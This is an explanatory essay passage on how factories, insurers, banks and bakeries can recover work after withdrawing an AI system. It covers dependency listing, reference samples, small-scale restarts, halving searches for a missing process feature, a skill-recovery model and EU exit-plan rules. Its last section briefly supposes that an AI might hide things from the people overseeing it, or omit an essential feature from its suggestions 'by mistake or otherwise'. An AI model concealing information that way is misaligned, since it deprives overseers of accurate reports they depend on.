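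These plans let patients benefit from improvements sooner, and they are much stricter than letting a supplier update a model at will. But they protect mainly against effects the company anticipated when it wrote them. A company in 1998 could have listed a new stabilizer as a planned change to Eprex, tested the drug as usual and approved it, because it was not testing for the effects of the stopper, which caused the harm.

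Continuous optimization is furthest from Copy Exactly, because the AI keeps changing the settings. It may also make the kind of compensating adjustment that Intel prohibited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI controls the thickness of a coating on metal parts. A conveyor carries the parts under a spray nozzle and then through an oven, where they spend 10 minutes. As the nozzle clogs, its flow falls by 10%, so the AI slows the conveyor by 10%. This restores the thickness, but the parts now spend just over 11 minutes in the oven. If the longer heating makes the coating brittle, the factory may not find out until parts crack in use.

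Ordinary automatic controllers have made such corrections for decades, and engineers can limit the danger by setting an alarm for when the corrections grow too large. Limiting the danger is harder when an AI makes small corrections to 50 settings at once. After a failure, the engineers may have to search thousands of recorded changes for the cause, whereas Intel's engineers had only two possible causes to check.

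A factory could compromise by letting the AI experiment on one production line, then freezing the best settings and copying them to the others. This would delay each improvement, but engineers could compare the lines before relying on the new settings. The settings might still depend on some peculiarity of the first line, as Thompson's circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model. Exact copying can't prevent this when the peculiarity is in the equipment, but checking each step on the second line might reveal it before any product ships.

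## What recovery after dropping AI would require

Intel could compare each new factory with one that was still running. An organization that drops an AI system can have the same advantage, but only if it starts while the system is still there. It then has seven things to do:

1. List what the AI did and what relied on it.
2. Keep reference samples and an acceptance test that people can trust.
3. Restart a reduced version of the process without the AI.
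4. Compare it with the old process.
5. Find any feature that is missing.
6. Turn that feature into a written requirement and monitor it.
7. Retrain people.

Some withdrawals will never reach step 5 because the product turns out fine. Several proposals from 2026 cover parts of the sequence, but most have not been put into practice.

### Listing what the AI did

If a company logs every request the system receives and everywhere its answers go for a full year, the log will include uses that nobody would think to mention in a meeting. Such a log might have helped the Finnish accountants, who could not ask for a function they had never heard of, even though their old program had been producing its results for years.

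*From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) covers how factories recover from ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's computers until it pays. Chiu starts with one product and works backward, drawing a graph of everything required to make it, including machines, data, people, materials and suppliers. The graph includes things that a list of computers would leave out, such as the service that synchronizes all the clocks.

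Both methods find only dependencies that leave a trace or that somebody can name. Neither would reveal that the bakers have been making their dough wetter to compensate for a camera model that leaves loaves in the oven too long. A company can narrow down where such dependencies may be by finding out which parts of the work nobody can explain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a way for companies that build advanced AI to check whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people have to explain the design, the choices behind it and how it fails, without help from an AI. If they can't, the company stops releasing anything that depends on the work until they can. They don't have to explain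 why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field as a whole understands this poorly.

If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one case. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Sampling can therefore warn of a problem, but a full list of what people don't understand would require examining every important part. A setting nobody can explain may not be essential, but it is a good candidate for an experiment while the AI is still running.

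These audits have no track record yet. The paper describes its own grading rules as immature and proposes a pilot in which a failed audit would not restrict anyone's work.

### Samples and a test that people can trust

A reference sample of a material or machine part is a piece of the old output. The equivalent for an AI's decisions is a set of saved inputs, the AI's answers to them, and a record of the outcomes.

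Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for removing an AI system. One of the first steps is to archive the system's outputs, its decision logs and snapshots of the data. Later steps include comparing written procedures from before and after, and naming an officer responsible for any remaining problems, which Frimpong calls "AI debris". These can be lost trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skills, contaminated data, routines still built around the AI, and unrepaired harm to people.

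An AI's past decisions can make a reference sample unreliable. Suppose an insurer uses AI to sort claims into simple and complex ones for five years, then gives the job to clerks. If it grades the clerks against last year's files, it is measuring how well they imitate the AI, including its mistakes. It needs some claims that people sorted independently of the AI, ideally before the insurer adopted it.

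Frimpong's best-documented case is a system that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and according to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received redress. Removing the system did not end its effects. But most of the damage fell on families outside the authority, so the case is weak evidence about whether the authority could still do its own work. Frimpong acknowledges that his other case, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, is even weaker evidence because nobody has published an account of the tool's lasting effects.

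He reports no trial of the protocol and gives a good reason why organizations may avoid it. They would have to write down evidence of their own failures, which others could then use against them. He thinks regulators or large customers would have to demand the protocol and offer some protection to those who report honestly.

The acceptance test has to work without the AI too. If one model both runs a process and inspects the product, withdrawing it removes both the process and the test. Engineers should also try the test on products that failed in use, because a test that passes those is missing something, even if it works well on good ones. The obstacles are mostly practical: samples age, companies throw their failures away, and privacy rules may require them to delete personal data from old decisions.

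*AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) would deal with part of this when somebody first delivers the work. Its framework for education and research lets people explore and draft with AI they can't inspect, but the finished work has to remain usable, checkable and transferable without the original model. The work comes with a record of its origin, the conditions under which it is valid, a rule for what to do when it fails, and a note of the resources it needs.

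Under this framework, Thompson would have had to state that his first circuit worked perfectly only in one corner of one chip, though he could not have listed conditions he had never thought of. A process that calls the original model for every loaf would fail outright. Shintani illustrates the framework by scoring worked examples, such as a system that turns lectures into quizzes, but scoring examples is very different from removing the AI from a working factory.

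### Restarting on a small scale

Chiu's main proposal is "minimum viable factory recovery", which means finding the smallest trusted set of systems, people, data and suppliers a plant needs to safely make something worth having. In Chiu's example, a plant makes one product family on one production cell for 48 hours, while staff approve quality and confirm supplies by hand. They may use an older backup they have checked instead of a newer one that attackers may have reached.

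Chiu also writes this as a condition. Let *M* be the limited production the plant wants to resume, and *D*(*M*) everything it needs. The plant can go ahead if every item *d* in *D*(*M*) satisfies

*A*(*d*) ≥ *a*, *T*(*d*) ≥ *t*, *E*(*d*) ≥ *e* and *S*(*d*) = approved.

*A* is how available the item is, *T* how far staff trust it, *E* how good their evidence is, and *S* its safety status. The plant sets minimum levels *a*, *t* and *e* for the first three. An item has to pass on all four, so a machine's perfect condition can't make up for a password that an intruder may know.

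The same approach would suit a bakery that has dropped its camera model. It could bake only the standard loaf, 50 a day instead of 500, with someone standing at the oven. Chiu would also want the owner to decide beforehand who may approve the bread, when the arrangement ends and what would make them stop.

Restarting at small scale is possible because people can cope with the lower volume, fewer things have to work at once, and a bad batch costs less. But some processes work differently at small scale, and rare faults are harder to find. In a bakery, for example, a half-empty oven may heat differently, and a day's output of 50 loaves has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one loaf in 500.

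The condition also covers only what is in *D*(*M*), a list people made. The bread can still come out flat even if every item on the list passes. Such a failed restart is useful because it is the first sign that the list is missing something.

Chiu has not tried the method in a factory, and the results in a comparison of three recovery plans are illustrative. But some organizations hit by cyberattacks have restarted in stages, beginning with manual or limited operations, according to the public reports that Chiu reviewed.

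### Comparing the old and new processes

Engineers next measure both processes at every step they can and list the differences. This is easiest while the old process still runs, because they can then run both on the same flour, reports or jobs.

The list of differences will be much shorter if the company changes little besides replacing the AI with people. If they work in the same building, with the same machines and suppliers, nearly every difference will have to do with the AI. The Fogbank team did not have this advantage.

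When an AI has been adjusting the settings, a particularly useful experiment is for engineers to rerun its settings from a good week without the AI. If the product is good, the settings were enough, at least under those conditions. If it is bad, the AI was probably responding to something that changed during production, such as humidity, and the engineers should look at what its sensors were measuring.

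If the old process is gone, engineers have to rely on samples and records. Samples are usually more useful because engineers can still measure properties that nobody recorded.

### Searching for the missing feature

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new process makes a bad product and the engineers have listed 200 differences from the old one. One of the old features is essential and acts alone. The engineers restore 100 of the old features and make a batch. If the batch is good, the essential feature is among those 100. Otherwise, it is among the other 100. By testing about half of the remaining candidates each time, they can find the feature in at most eight tests.

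If the product needs two of the 200 old features together, and restoring only one does nothing, there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the possibilities, so 14 tests can distinguish only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 pairs, and the engineers need at least 15 tests.

Sixteen tests are enough to find both essential features. They number the features from 1 to 200, and in each test they restore every feature up to a chosen number. The batch is good only when this includes both essential features, so they can find the higher-numbered one in eight tests by halving the range each time. They then keep that one in place and find the other the same way in eight more tests.

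| Invented case | Tests | At two weeks a test | At ten minutes a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One essential feature | At most 8 | 16 weeks | 80 minutes |
| Two features needed together | At least 15 | 30 weeks | 2.5 hours |
| Feature not on the list | No number is enough | Search fails | Search fails |

The two time columns largely explain why a hidden dependency is less trouble in software than in a material. The arithmetic also relies on some generous assumptions:

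- The essential feature is on the list.
- The engineers can restore any combination of the old features.
- Restoring the others never spoils a batch.
- Every test gives the right answer, and nothing else changes during the search.

If the feature is not on the list, every batch is bad, but halving the list still ends with one candidate, which is unrelated to the problem. The engineers can avoid this by first making a batch with all 200 features restored. If that batch is bad too, they need a longer list. They can't restore all the features if the old building no longer exists.

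Tests can also give wrong results. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Running every test five times and taking the majority result raises this to 93%, but requires 40 batches, which would take 80 weeks if run one after another.

Making batches in parallel saves far more time. The engineers can number the features from 1 to 200, write each number with eight binary digits, and make eight batches together. In the first they restore every feature whose first digit is 1, in the second every feature whose second digit is 1, and so on. The good batches show which digits of the essential feature's number are 1, and the search takes two weeks. If all eight are bad, the feature is not on the list. This works only for a feature that acts alone, and the factory needs eight pilot lines.

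Engineers would rarely suspect all 200 features equally. An experienced baker might try the water first and find the cause in one test. This is another reason to keep experienced people, though their instincts are less useful for a feature that only the AI ever controlled.

### Writing the feature down

Once the engineers know which feature matters, they have to find out how much of it the process needs. They make batches at several levels until they have a lower and an upper limit. They should also remove the feature and check that the product fails, in case the good batches had another cause. They then add the limits, and the reason for them, to the specification, and someone has to measure the feature in every batch.

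Recovery requires a feature that people can measure. The amount of an impurity is easy to specify, but an AI's judgment of when a loaf is done may depend on dozens of small cues. A bakery could replace the AI with a timer and a thermometer, which would be easier to monitor but probably not as good.

The other obstacle is impatience. A company that has lost months of production will want to end its recovery work as soon as the product passes, as the baker did.

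### Retraining people

Retraining is last on the list because people can't learn a new requirement until somebody has found it. Other training has to begin much earlier, since the small restart and the search both need skilled workers. Training is fairly easy while the company has experienced staff, written procedures and real work to practice on. Without them, it can be very slow. The accountants needed about two years, even with courses and consultants.

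Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of losing and regaining skill. *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning, at a basic rate *α*. People learn faster when they already know something and do more of the work themselves, and more slowly as they approach full capability. The second part is forgetting, at a rate *β*, which grows with delegation. The small number *ε* represents people's residual ability to relearn a task from almost nothing.

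A second equation describes delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

People delegate more when the AI's capability *K* exceeds their own and when the average delegation *D̄* is higher. The constants *γ* and *δ* set the strength of each effect. If a company withdraws the AI completely, *D* stays at 0, so only the learning part of the first equation remains.

Park and colleagues report that recovery takes longer as residual capability falls:

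| Residual capability *ε* | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28.0 units |
| 0.10 | About 43 units |
| 0.01 | 77.8 units |

The middle figure comes from solving the equation for a climb from 1% to 50% of full capability with *α* = 0.05. The other two figures are from the paper, and the same calculation reproduces them almost exactly. The paper suggests keeping *ε* above about 0.10 by maintaining training programs, documentation and apprenticeships.

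These recovery times are calculated from estimated rates of forgetting and learning, not from observations of people recovering. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to four studies of people who used AI or other automation, using one measurement of decline from each. One was the Polish colonoscopy study, which may not have found a loss of skill. They estimated a learning rate of 0.013 from school mathematics scores in 15 countries as internet use spread, a very different setting from workers relearning a job. Using that rate instead of 0.05 would make every recovery time almost four times as long.

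The units have no fixed length because the forgetting rates are per session in one study, per week in another and per month in the other two, so 77.8 units could be a year and a half or several years. Park and colleagues cite one piece of early evidence on recovery, from students who had used a more restrained AI tutor, but those students' scores had never fallen, so they had nothing to recover.

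The model's most pessimistic prediction is for a complete loss of capability. Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from 0 to 50% would take about 2,000 units, and conclude that a society might need centuries to undo a decade of delegation. But their equation gives about 92 units. The 2,000 figure equals 1/(*αε*), which assumes that learning stays at its slow starting rate, whereas in the equation it speeds up as people improve.

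The paper says that the evidence supports its forgetting rates but not its model's predictions of sudden collapse and slow recovery, which still need testing. Its advice to keep some training going is sensible even without the model.

### How the three ways of dropping AI differ

A company that replaces one model with another needs much less recovery work than one that returns the tasks to people. A company that keeps the AI's output but stops changing it can postpone most of the recovery work.

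| | Another model takes over | People take over | The output stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare in advance | Saved inputs and answers | Trained staff, manual tools, lower targets | Exact copies of the design, its tools and its tests |
| Hardest step | Comparing answers in unusual cases | Retraining | Finding out which parts can safely change |
| Likely failure | A believable wrong answer | Slow work and bad batches | Nothing at first, then a fault after a small change |

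Engineers can often run thousands of comparisons a day with a new model, so even searching through many differences may be quick. Approval and changes to the surrounding software can take much longer, judging by the Pentagon's seven months.

When people take over from the AI, all seven steps apply, and the company has to allow for lower output. This is also the case where it is hardest to tell a missing feature from a beginner's mistake.

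Freezing the output gives the company time, which it should use to collect samples, train people and vary a few conditions on purpose. Otherwise, it may have to start the search years later, when fewer people remember the AI.

### Trial withdrawals and exit plans

A company can find out how ready it is to work without AI by switching the AI off temporarily. The Polish hospitals did this, though only as an experiment. Similarly, Park and colleagues note that US regulators recommend that airline pilots fly by hand more often in quiet phases of flight.

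In simulations by Park and colleagues, doing 20% of the work without AI raises long-term capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still have less than a third of full skill. Doing 40% without AI raises capability to 0.528. These figures come from the same largely untested model, so they are a poor guide to how much practice a real company needs.

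A trial has to last long enough for problems to appear. If a difficult kind of case turns up at random about once a month, a one-day trial has a 3% chance of including one, a one-month trial has a 63% chance, and a three-month trial has a 95% chance. The accountants' missing allocations were discovered only some months after the switch, so a one-week trial of Excel would probably have looked like a success.

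Staff can also spoil a trial without the AI unintentionally, by finishing the difficult work the day before or looking up the AI's old answers. In medicine, such a trial may put patients at risk. It is safer to keep the AI running but hide its findings while the doctor works alone, then show them before the patient leaves. The hospital can then compare the two sets of findings directly, and the doctor can still check anything the AI marked.

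The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires some planning of this kind from banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU. Since January 2025, they have had to have an exit strategy for every outside IT service that supports a critical or important function, which would normally include an AI model they rent. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring it in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. They must also be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming the quality of their service to clients.

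These are useful duties, and the Pentagon would have had an easier time in 2026 with such a plan for Claude. But DORA is mainly about losing a supplier. A bank can satisfy it by switching to another AI model, even if none of its staff can do the work themselves. The law is also unclear about what counts as sufficient testing. If a bank only talks through the plan in a meeting, it will test the dependencies on its list and learn little about any others.

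### Whether another AI could do the reverse engineering

Much of this preparation may look unnecessary if a company can ask another AI to work out what the old one was doing. The second AI could read years of logs in an afternoon, compare the two processes, and suggest causes that other factories have encountered.

This objection is strong when a company loses a single supplier. In software, an AI can also run the tests itself, and the whole search may take hours. In a factory, it would help less with the search than one might expect. If it could show that the essential feature was among 25 of the 200, the engineers would need five tests instead of eight and would save six weeks out of 16. The AI would help far more if nobody had listed the essential feature and it added that feature to the list, because the search can't succeed without it.

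The objection is weak if AI in general is unavailable, for example because a government has banned its use in some field or an attack has cut off the data centers. A company could prepare for such an attack by keeping a frozen model on its own computers, provided it had the hardware to run it.

Recovery is harder when people drop an AI system because they fear that it hides things or makes subtle mistakes. Another model may have the same faults, especially if its makers trained it on similar data. People can still use some of its suggestions safely. If it proposes adding an impurity, engineers can compare a batch that contains the impurity with one that doesn't, and they don't have to trust the AI to believe the result. But if its list of possibly essential features omits the one that matters, by mistake or otherwise, engineers can test every item correctly and still not find it.

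The best time to use AI for recovery is before anyone drops the AI. While the old process still works, an AI can help people list its dependencies and plan experiments that change conditions that have never varied. The engineers can run those experiments themselves and compare each result with a product they know is good.
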